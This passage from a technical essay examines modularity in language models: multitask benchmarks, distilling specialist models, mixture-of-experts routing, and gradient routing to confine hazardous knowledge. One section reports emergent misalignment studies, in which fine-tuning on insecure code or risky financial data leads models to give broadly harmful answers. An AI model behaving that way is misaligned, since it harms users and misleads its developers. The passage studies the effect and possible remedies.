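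| Chinese examination questions (C-Eval) | 90.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| School mathematics in many languages (MGSM) | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| Practical programming tasks (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench-V2) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Although the company made these measurements itself, they are strong evidence that a single objective can train a network to do very different tasks well. The range of tasks is still limited. None of these tests involves steering a vehicle, which was on Drexler's list, and Tesla and Waymo still train networks specifically for that.

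### Transfer between languages, text and images

Drexler's report already contained one measurement of whether learning many tasks makes a network worse at each. A Google translation network with 278 million weights handled 12 language pairs and came "reasonably close" to the best networks trained on one pair each. Twelve separate networks of that size would have needed more than 3 billion weights in total. The shared network also gave sentences with the same meaning similar internal vectors, whichever language they came from, which suggests that it had learned some features of meaning that the languages share.

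Text and images make a harder test. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, with up to 4 billion active weights, to compare two layouts. In early fusion, words and image patches enter one transformer together. In late fusion, a separate vision encoder processes the image first. Both layouts improved at almost exactly the same rate as computation increased. The loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.049, where *C* is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation reduced it by about 11 per cent.

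The layouts did differ in how best to use more computation. Under the fitted formulas, if computation increases a hundredfold, the best main transformer is about 11 times larger with early fusion and 19 times larger with late fusion. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory.

The undivided layout was slightly ahead at small sizes, and the gap closed as the models grew, whereas Shah's crossover point suggests that the divided layout should win while models are small. But Shukor and colleagues did not pretrain the vision encoder. In practice developers often pretrain it separately, and the resulting systems need remarkably little further data. The experiment therefore shows that a separate encoder has no inherent advantage, but it does not rule out an advantage from training the encoder separately.

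An average across tasks can also hide a trade-off between them. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) studies when to add images to training, and models the loss as shared progress plus a penalty for competition between the two kinds of data. At any given model size, mixing them from the beginning preserved text performance, while adding images later favoured vision performance, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

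Several experiments find that training on text helps models with images much more than training on images helps them with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were each trained on 50 billion image tokens, plus between 0 and 200 billion text tokens. Each addition of text improved both image understanding and image generation. The loss fell even for images generated without a written prompt, so the benefit didn't come only from understanding prompts better.

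The model with the most text had trained on five times as much data in total, so this experiment doesn't show whether more images would have helped as much. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) addresses that question more directly and finds that varied pretraining works better than adding more data for the target task. Drexler expected intensive, focused training to work better.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs with and without images. Their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same at every size. The runs with images did better on coding, common sense and general understanding, so they probably did slightly worse on some of the other benchmarks. Images therefore do little harm to a language model's text performance, but a company that sells only text services has no strong reason to include them.

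### One model against three specialists

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually direct comparison of specialist and combined models on text tasks. The team started from one model with 3 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to make three specialists, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. They also trained single models to do all three. The table shows the average scores.

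| System | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| One model, mixed reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| One model, basic distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| One model, improved distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

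In every row, a model of the same size answers each question. But the specialists together have three times as many weights as the single model trained on all three subjects, and they had a perfect router because the researchers labelled each question with its subject. With those advantages, the specialists scored 3.4 points higher than the single model.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate others, its teachers. Here the student writes an answer, and the teacher that specialises in that subject gives its own probabilities for each token. Basic distillation recovered only 36 per cent of what the specialists had gained. Interference, with the three teachers pulling the shared weights in different directions, probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The teachers disagreed strongly on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, and leaving out the tokens with the most disagreement made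 the student worse.

The main fault was that subjects with longer answers had more influence on the model's weights. Answers in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while answers to instructions averaged only 409. Instructions therefore made up 20 per cent of the prompts but 1 per cent of the tokens, and had almost no influence on the weights. Three changes raised the recovery to 83 per cent: weighting each subject equally, shifting effort towards whichever subject was furthest behind its teacher, and keeping the comparison with the teacher up to date.

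Gao and colleagues tested one small model and three subjects, so the remaining gap of 1.1 points may not hold elsewhere. Still, the apparent limit on how many tasks one network can hold may come largely from how developers divide its training. Gao and colleagues also combined the specialists' weights directly, without training a student. The better of two methods scored 30.46 overall, higher than mixed reinforcement learning, which suggests that the three skills had not changed the network in incompatible ways.

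### Specialists that do not survive the merger

Large developers use the same method. For V3.2, DeepSeek started from one pretrained network and trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. These specialists then generated training examples for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that models trained on these examples scored only slightly below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively eliminated the difference, but it gives no figures with this claim.

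For V4, DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teachers. The student minimises

*L* = Σ *wᵢ* · *D*(student ‖ teacher *i*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight given to each teacher and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the student rates two possible tokens as equally likely and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, *D* is 0.51. It reaches zero only when they agree. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this largely avoids the losses that often come with mixed training or with merging weights. The South Korean model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists in the same way, among them one for programming and one for office work.

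This preserves the modularity Drexler feared losing, but only during development. A separate team can train a mathematics specialist intensively, test it against its own specification and discard it if it fails. But each specialist is a complete language model, and the student imitates its behaviour without taking over any of its parts. Nobody can then locate the mathematics specialist inside the merged network, just as the networks that absorbed their written steps no longer contained those steps. To fix a fault, engineers can repair the specialist and distil again, but that changes weights on which every other subject depends.

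The specialists' test results may not carry over either. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a small model that had learned arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They trained a teacher on problems of 11 to 14 steps and distilled it into a student. The student gained 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but only 76 to 86 per cent on problems of 15 to 17 steps.

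With an 8-billion-weight model and real mathematics tests, students reached 97 per cent of their specialist teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On the harder ones, they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from, and the teachers had lost even more. These losses partly reflect how the researchers sorted the benchmarks, because they classed one as outside the training range if any specialist's score on it had fallen to 97 per cent or less of its original value. Their test with a larger general model as the teacher is more convincing. That teacher was better than the student on most of the harder problems, yet the student still lost 3 points on them.

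They also distilled pairs of skills and tested tasks that need both. A student trained in programming and handling long documents improved on every test of the separate skills, but did only about as well as before on programming questions about long documents. Across three such pairs, students scored 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher on the combined task. Some gap was likely because the teachers were stronger models from outside, but the first student's lack of improvement on the combined task is harder to explain. Shah expected integrated systems to benefit from connections between fields, but putting two skills into the same weights evidently doesn't guarantee those connections. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, broader training data and a stronger teacher together eliminated the losses on harder problems.

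### Testing a model from outside

Developers test the merged model as a whole, one field at a time. DeepSeek's benchmarks measure the services a model provides rather than the parts of its network. Those for pretrained networks fall into four groups: knowledge; language and reasoning; programming and mathematics; and long documents. For finished models, DeepSeek adds practical work such as Chinese writing, web search, office tasks and programming projects.

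In the earlier table, V4-Pro improved on V3.2 in seven of the eight rows but scored 4.7 points lower on practical programming, even though it did much better on short programs. If the system had a separate programming component, engineers could have kept the old one while updating the rest.

Testing each field separately also leaves out combinations of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and few benchmarks target any of them. Wang and colleagues' programming student would have passed a review that tested each of its skills separately. Developers also look for side effects where they expect them, so they may miss others.

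### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task directly tests whether its functions are separable. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives Betley's rates of harmful answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions. The second rate is the better guide to the models' general behaviour.

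As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned on the same flawed code presented as material for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself had not damaged the network. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples imply that their author is teaching a class or handing a customer unsafe software.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in different model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning changes very little. A single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind in common use, can be enough to cause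 it. Such an adapter alters a grid of weights by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, so for a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

The exact rates are less reliable than the finding that the effect exists. A language model usually judges the answers, and according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a different judge or threshold can produce very different rates for the same answers. A single rate also doesn't show whether a model is misaligned or has just become worse in general. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, along with capability and coherence, and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

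Researchers disagree about why such narrow data has such wide effects. One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to write like many kinds of author, and skilful but harmful training examples are evidence for a harmful one. The model uses its estimate of the author on every subject, so the change appears everywhere. The other explanation is that training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

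*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these accounts on a model with 14 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal vectors already contained a small set of directions that the researchers associated with the author's character. Removing these directions from the vectors throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. But removing them from the weight updates left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent. This favours the first account, because if the breadth came from updates spilling over in those directions, removing the directions from the updates should have reduced misalignment. However, this result comes from one model, and the spillover could happen another way.

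Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add evidence that the harm from narrow training depends partly on the original model. The training worsened answers to some questions more than others, and the model's internal activity on a question beforehand partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

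An average rate of 6 per cent unacceptable answers is not hard for a developer to detect. If the developer asked fifty questions drawn from the same mixture, the chance that every answer would be acceptable is only about one in twenty. But a team that had fine-tuned a model on code might well test only its code, and even a general test can miss an effect that varies by subject if it leaves out the subjects most affected.

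Removing the directions during fine-tuning is a remedy that acts on one identified function, the kind Drexler thought opaque networks might not allow. The function is not specific to any task and affects answers about code, money and medicine, whereas Drexler expected the divisions inside a broad system to follow its subjects. Engineers also have to know which directions to remove. In the Llama experiment, steering towards honesty made the model more honest than it had been before the financial training, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

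## Mixture-of-experts models: parts without assigned roles

Many recent language models split some of their layers into separate sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. On a diagram, such a mixture-of-experts model looks like the system of specialists that Drexler expected, and the translation network he cited was an early model of this kind. But developers split the layers to get more out of the same amount of computation, and they rarely try to make the parts intelligible.

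### One token through four experts

After attention, the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens, an ordinary transformer layer has one feedforward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several, and a router that chooses between them. The router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a grid of weights, which gives each expert a score *sᵢ*, and turns the scores into probabilities, *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*). Only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer multiplies each one's output by its probability and adds the results:

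*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs two per token. For the token "integral", the router gives them scores of 1, 2, −1 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.24, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.09, so A and B run. If A returns the vector (−2, 5) and B returns (4, 0), the layer's output is 0.24 × (−2, 5) + 0.64 × (4, 0), or about (2.1, 1.2). Some models rescale the two probabilities to add up to one before computing this sum. C and D don't run, so this token doesn't contribute to training their weights. The next layer has its own router and experts, so its expert B has no particular connection to this layer's expert B.

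The layer stores the weights of four experts but runs only two of them for each token. Large models have many more experts. According to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. The extra weights improve performance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared a mixture of experts with an undivided model that used the same number of weights per token and trained on the same 130 billion tokens. The mixture scored 37.5 on a broad test of knowledge, and the undivided model scored 33.0. The mixture needs more memory, however, because the computer has to keep every expert ready for the next token.

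### Why load balancing works against subject experts

An expert that the router happens to favour early in training learns more, so the router favours it even more. Without intervention, models tend to end up using only a few experts, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty to the training loss:

*L* = *n* Σ *fᵢ* · *Pᵢ*,

where *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives it. If four experts share the work equally, every *fᵢ* and *Pᵢ* is a quarter and *L* is 1. If one expert does everything, *L* is 4.

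Whether this penalty discourages specialisation depends on which tokens the developer counts. In a model that runs one expert per token, suppose A handles mathematics, B law, C poetry and D code. Over a batch with equal amounts of each, *L* is 1, so the penalty doesn't discourage this division. But when many processors train a model in parallel, each often computes the penalty on its own small share of the batch, which may contain only a document or two. If that share is a single mathematics article, A processes every token and *L* is 4. Training then pushes the model to spread the article over all four experts, and to do the same with every poem and contract. The experts are then most likely to specialise in things that nearly every document contains, such as punctuation, prepositions and common verbs.

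*Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that experts hardly specialised by subject when the penalty was computed on small shares of the batch. Computing it on the whole batch improved the models' performance, and the router chose some experts for more than a fifth of mathematics tokens. DeepSeek adjusted a bias on each expert's score instead of relying on a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that this also produced more specialised experts than a penalty on each sequence of text.

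Balance and specialisation can coexist. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a perfectly balanced division between sharply different experts exists, although training may not find it. Developers can also directly train experts to specialise. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a training loss that sends each task mostly to its own expert, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training, but it requires someone to label the tasks first.

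### Where the tokens go

The simplest test of specialisation is to count how often the router chooses each expert for different kinds of text. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) applied this test to an early open-weight model and found that the router used the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The proportions differed slightly only for a collection of mathematics problems. The clear patterns were related to the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent computer code always went to the same experts.

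*OpenMoE* (2024) also reported that most experts did not specialise by subject, though different natural languages went to noticeably different experts. Many tokens went to the same few experts whatever the context. Load balancing may be partly responsible, since *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) notes that OpenMoE computed its load-balancing penalty on small shares of the batch.

Experts in another model were easier to describe. *OLMoE* (2024) identifies one that handled geographical terms, two that handled connecting words such as "Therefore", and one that handled words for family members. The family expert was also among the three most active in its layer on text from books, because books mention families far more often than scientific papers do. An engineer looking only at routing statistics could easily have labelled it a literature expert.

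DeepSeek tried to make experts divide the work more sharply. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes many small experts alongside a few shared ones, which run on every token and are meant to hold common knowledge so that the others need not duplicate it. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* summarises DeepSeek's tests of switching some experts off. Losing the shared experts severely damaged the model, and losing the top sixteenth of the routed experts in each layer also did significant harm. The remaining experts evidently could not replace the missing ones, but that could be true whether experts specialise in prepositions or in physics, so it is poor evidence for specialisation by subject.

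Researchers still disagree about whether some experts specialize in particular subjects. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report finding such experts in ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion weights. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that nobody should expect a router's groupings to match human ones unless training includes an explicit objective to make them match.

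### What one expert contains

Two studies that looked in finer detail than whole experts help explain the disagreement. Lasy and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted descriptions of those features into about 50 groups by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. Lasy and colleagues take a single group as the sign of a subject expert. That standard is strict, because a medical expert might well have anatomy features in one group and drug features in another. Even so, 11 groups is closer to the random figure than to one.

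They suggest that this mixture may help the model, because subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, much as unrelated features can share neurons. If so, better load balancing alone would not produce experts that each handle a single subject.

A mixed expert may still be identifiable if engineers list everything it responds to. Lasy and colleagues generated such descriptions and had a language model use them to predict which tokens an expert would receive. For gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions scored 0.49, while descriptions based only on the words each expert tends to receive scored 0.30. The improvement is in predicting when an expert runs, but an engineer also needs to know what the expert does when it runs.

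In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual neurons inside experts in six models by how much each contributed to a layer's output, and selected the top 6.25 per cent for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, while different subjects shared only 15 to 24 per cent. The models are therefore partly specialised by subject, but this specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to one subject, and these experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Routing statistics can therefore show a preference for a subject even though no expert is devoted to it.

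The set of neurons also depended on the form of the task. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same category, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and those for tasks requiring written answers overlapped by only 35 per cent on average. A group of neurons labelled "medicine" may therefore be partly specific to multiple-choice questions.

### What happens when engineers remove a group of experts

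A router can send tokens to an expert whose output makes little difference, so removing experts is a better test of their role than counting tokens. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere. It has 218 billion weights, 25 billion of them active for each token, and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of three languages and three skills, they selected the 16 experts with the most disproportionate use. They fixed the groups and predictions before removing any experts. They then prevented the router from choosing a group, so the next-ranked experts took over.

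A group counted as a module if removing it harmed its own language or skill more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed every other language or skill of the same kind at most a third as much. The table shows how much the loss per token rose.

| Group removed | Own language or skill | Same, after removing random experts | Worst-affected other | Other as share of own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
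| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 24% |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 33% |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 59% |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 22% |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 35% |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

(The random column gives the average harm plus two standard deviations.)

Only the Arabic group met both conditions once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Without that group's experts, the model was about as uncertain about each Arabic token as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely ones, up from about 8. The Spanish group narrowly met the second condition, but failed it when the researchers repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise weights.

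Mathematics looks separable in the table but not in problem-solving tests. Removing its experts cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general questions, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Removing the code experts made the model much worse at predicting code, but it solved as many of 60 programming problems as before. An engineer could therefore reach different conclusions about which parts are separable depending on the test.

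The groups appear to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so choosing the experts separately for each layer might have produced cleaner groups. Command A+ may also be less neatly divided than some other models. In Alibaba's Qwen3, Salomone and colleagues found an overlap of 0.60 between the experts used for different languages and 0.19 between those used for a language and a task, where 1 means identical groups. The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40.

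The functions of jointly trained experts are therefore only partly identifiable and rarely separate cleanly. Testing individual experts is even further off, because the vectors an expert receives and produces have no specification, and its output is added to a sum that dozens of later layers will change.

### Joining experts that trained separately

If training does not give the experts clear roles, developers can assign roles by training each expert on different data. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made copies of one model, trained each copy separately on a subject such as mathematics or code, and installed the copies' feedforward networks side by side as experts. They averaged the remaining weights and trained the combined model to route tokens. This last stage adjusts all the weights using data from every subject, so an expert's role can drift, as the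 estimator's did in the braking example. It also requires every data owner to hand over their data.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint stage so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights. A newspaper publisher, for example, builds a small mixture with two experts, both copies of the public model's feedforward networks. It freezes one copy and the attention weights, and trains only the other copy on its articles. A hospital can do the same with medical texts. Neither organisation has access to the other's expert, but the two experts are compatible because both learned to work with the same frozen copy. When experts were trained without the frozen copy, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

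The router also has to work without joint training. It has one row of weights for each expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of its row and the token's vector. The publisher starts its row from an average of vectors that represent its documents, then trains the row along with its expert. The publisher joins the system by adding both. A small negative bias on each new expert's score keeps the router from sending it tokens that the public expert should handle.

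To opt out, the publisher deletes its expert and its row. Only those weights were trained on its articles, so deleting them removes the articles' influence completely. This guarantee is much stronger than a test showing that a model no longer seems to know something. Strictly, it applies only to the version that skips an optional last step, in which Shi and colleagues tune all the router's rows together on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data.

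A jointly trained mixture needs about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo for the same data, so Shi and colleagues made two comparisons. The table gives results for four experts: public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average of all tests | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with its joint stage on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
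| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Separate training lowers the score only slightly when computation is the limit, but by 3.7 points when data is the limit. The loss is much larger in programming, where even a model trained on the code data alone scored 22.4. An owner therefore could not predict from its own test results how well the combined system would perform.

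When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from an eight-expert version, the score for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. But news was an easy case because the expert contributed fairly little. The public model scored 76.0 on that test, and the full system scored 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would be a more demanding test of how self-contained an expert is.

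### Replacing one skill at a time

FlexOlmo adds knowledge to a pretrained model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the later training stages, in which a model learns how to behave. They trained four experts, each beside a frozen "anchor" copy of the original model's feedforward networks, then joined them and trained the router. Their results are the best evidence here that developers can test experts separately.

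| Skill | Original model | Expert with its anchor | All experts combined | One model retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Using software tools | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Each expert, tested alone, scored within a point of the combined system. The effects of upgrades were also fairly predictable. A new code expert scored 20.7 points higher than the old one in separate tests and raised the combined system's code score by 16.5. Scores in the other six categories changed by less than two points. Adding the safety expert, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and again changed other scores by less than two points. DeepSeek's distilled specialists can't be tested or upgraded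 separately in this way after they merge into one network.

Across all seven categories, the combined system averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for the fully retrained model. But the comparison favors the combined system, because it runs all five experts on every token while the retrained model has just one feedforward network per layer. When Morrison and colleagues ran only two experts per token, the mathematics score fell to 23.4, although an earlier version with just the anchor and the mathematics expert had scored 57.9. The router had presumably not learned to select the mathematics expert reliably, since the full system always used every expert.

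The experts are also less separable than FlexOlmo's. Morrison and colleagues could not keep all the shared weights frozen. The tool expert had to learn new symbols for calling software, and its score stayed at 20.3 until they unfroze the weights that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning also required changing the attention weights. They averaged these altered weights across the experts when joining them, so deleting an expert would leave part of its training in the average. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which presents another method for joining experts, recommends keeping the average that includes a removed expert's weights unless the purpose of the removal is to erase its data completely.

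### Letting documents define the groups

All these methods need someone to divide the data by subject or owner. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoided this in their model, EMO, by assuming that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. During training, EMO averages the router's probabilities over each document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool. The router must then select each token's eight experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. Load balancing usually counts tokens in small batches, which would spread each document's tokens across all the experts, so EMO counts tokens from many documents at once.

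After a trillion tokens of training, the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, whereas a standard mixture's groups matched parts of speech such as prepositions. The researchers then kept the experts most relevant to each subject and deleted the rest. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the standard mixture's score by about 10 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard mixture on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the fifth.

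The experiment shows that a group of experts is enough to handle its subject, but deleting the group may not remove that subject from the model. If an engineer deletes the medical experts, a good deal of medical knowledge may remain in the other experts, the attention weights and the one expert that runs on every token. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, but their tests of keeping a group do not establish that this would work.

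EMO's groups are readable and can be tested as small models on their own, which is more than a standard mixture offers. Replacing a group has only partly worked so far. When Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model, the full model improved but did not perform as well as the group on its own. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses removal more directly, by controlling which weights learn hazardous knowledge so that developers can delete the experts that hold it.

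## Training methods that confine a capability to chosen weights

Deleting a FlexOlmo expert removes the influence of its owner's data, but only because each expert trains separately. Gradient routing is meant to produce a removable part within a single training run. Developers label some of the training data, let that data change only a chosen region of the network, and train everything else as usual. Afterwards they can keep the region or delete it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, partly as a way to withhold dangerous capabilities such as knowledge that helps people make biological weapons.

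### Two kinds of text and two blocks of weights

Suppose a developer wants to confine knowledge of virology. A toy model has a core block with weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ and a removable region with weights *b*₁ and *b*₂. It computes

*y* = (*a*₁ + *b*₁) + (*a*₂ + *b*₂)·*v*,

where *v* is 1 for virology text and 0 for ordinary text. The correct output *t* is 3 for virology and 1 for ordinary text, the loss is ½(*y* − *t*)², and all four weights start at zero.

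The first text is about virology and has a label. The output is 0, the error is −3, and the derivative for every weight is also −3. Ordinary training would change the core and the region equally. Gradient routing multiplies each derivative by a mask, which is 1 where the text may change a weight and 0 where it may not. With a step size of 0.1, *b*₁ and *b*₂ rise to 0.3 and the core stays at zero. An ordinary text then gives an output of 0.3 and an error of −0.7, and the mask lets this text change only the core.

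| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology text: derivative | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Virology text: mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary text: derivative | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary text: mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The masks control which weights each text changes, but both blocks still contribute to every output. Training settles at *a*₁ = −1, *a*₂ = 0 and *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 2, which gives the right output for both kinds of text. However, the core relies on the region even for ordinary text, so if the developer deletes the region, the model outputs −1 for all text. Switching the region off whenever the model processes ordinary text prevents this. Training then settles at *a*₁ = 1 and *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and deleting the region leaves the output correct for ordinary text and wrong by 2 for virology.

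Cloud and colleagues checked the separation directly in a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They trained another network to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Drexler suggested this kind of check to find out what an opaque vector contains.

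### Why unlabelled text can end up in the same place

If developers can label virology text, they could delete it before training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful capabilities.

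However, filtering depends on finding the text. Suppose the labels miss one virology text. In the toy model, a filtered network has no region, so it outputs 1 where 3 is correct, and the core starts learning virology from the error of −2. In a routed network, unlabelled text runs through both blocks and may change both. But the trained region already supplies the missing 2, so the error is zero and the core learns nothing. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Absorption is only partial if the region is still learning. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ at 0.5, for example, the error is −1 and the core learns some virology.

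In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) prefers routing mainly because of absorption. If a network can use knowledge stored in the chosen weights, training does not push it to store the same knowledge elsewhere.

Cloud and colleagues found absorption in a language model with 303 million weights. They routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Absorption failed in a design with one expert for labelled text and another for everything else. That fits the explanation, because an expert that never runs on unlabelled text cannot reduce the errors on it.

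### The first removal tests

Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The target stories, about a fifth of the data, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They compared routing with filtering and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal vectors for the target text.

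With complete labels, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining. RMU caused the greatest loss on the target stories, but retraining on 64 of them reversed most of it. After retraining, routing did no better than RMU once Cloud and colleagues adjusted for the general damage routing had caused. With incomplete labels, routing removed more than filtering, both before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

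General damage was also severe in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with a short round of training on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, so the removal was far from complete. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the biology measurement hardly changed the result, which shows that the deleted units had also helped the model predict other words in those texts.

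### Selective Gradient Masking

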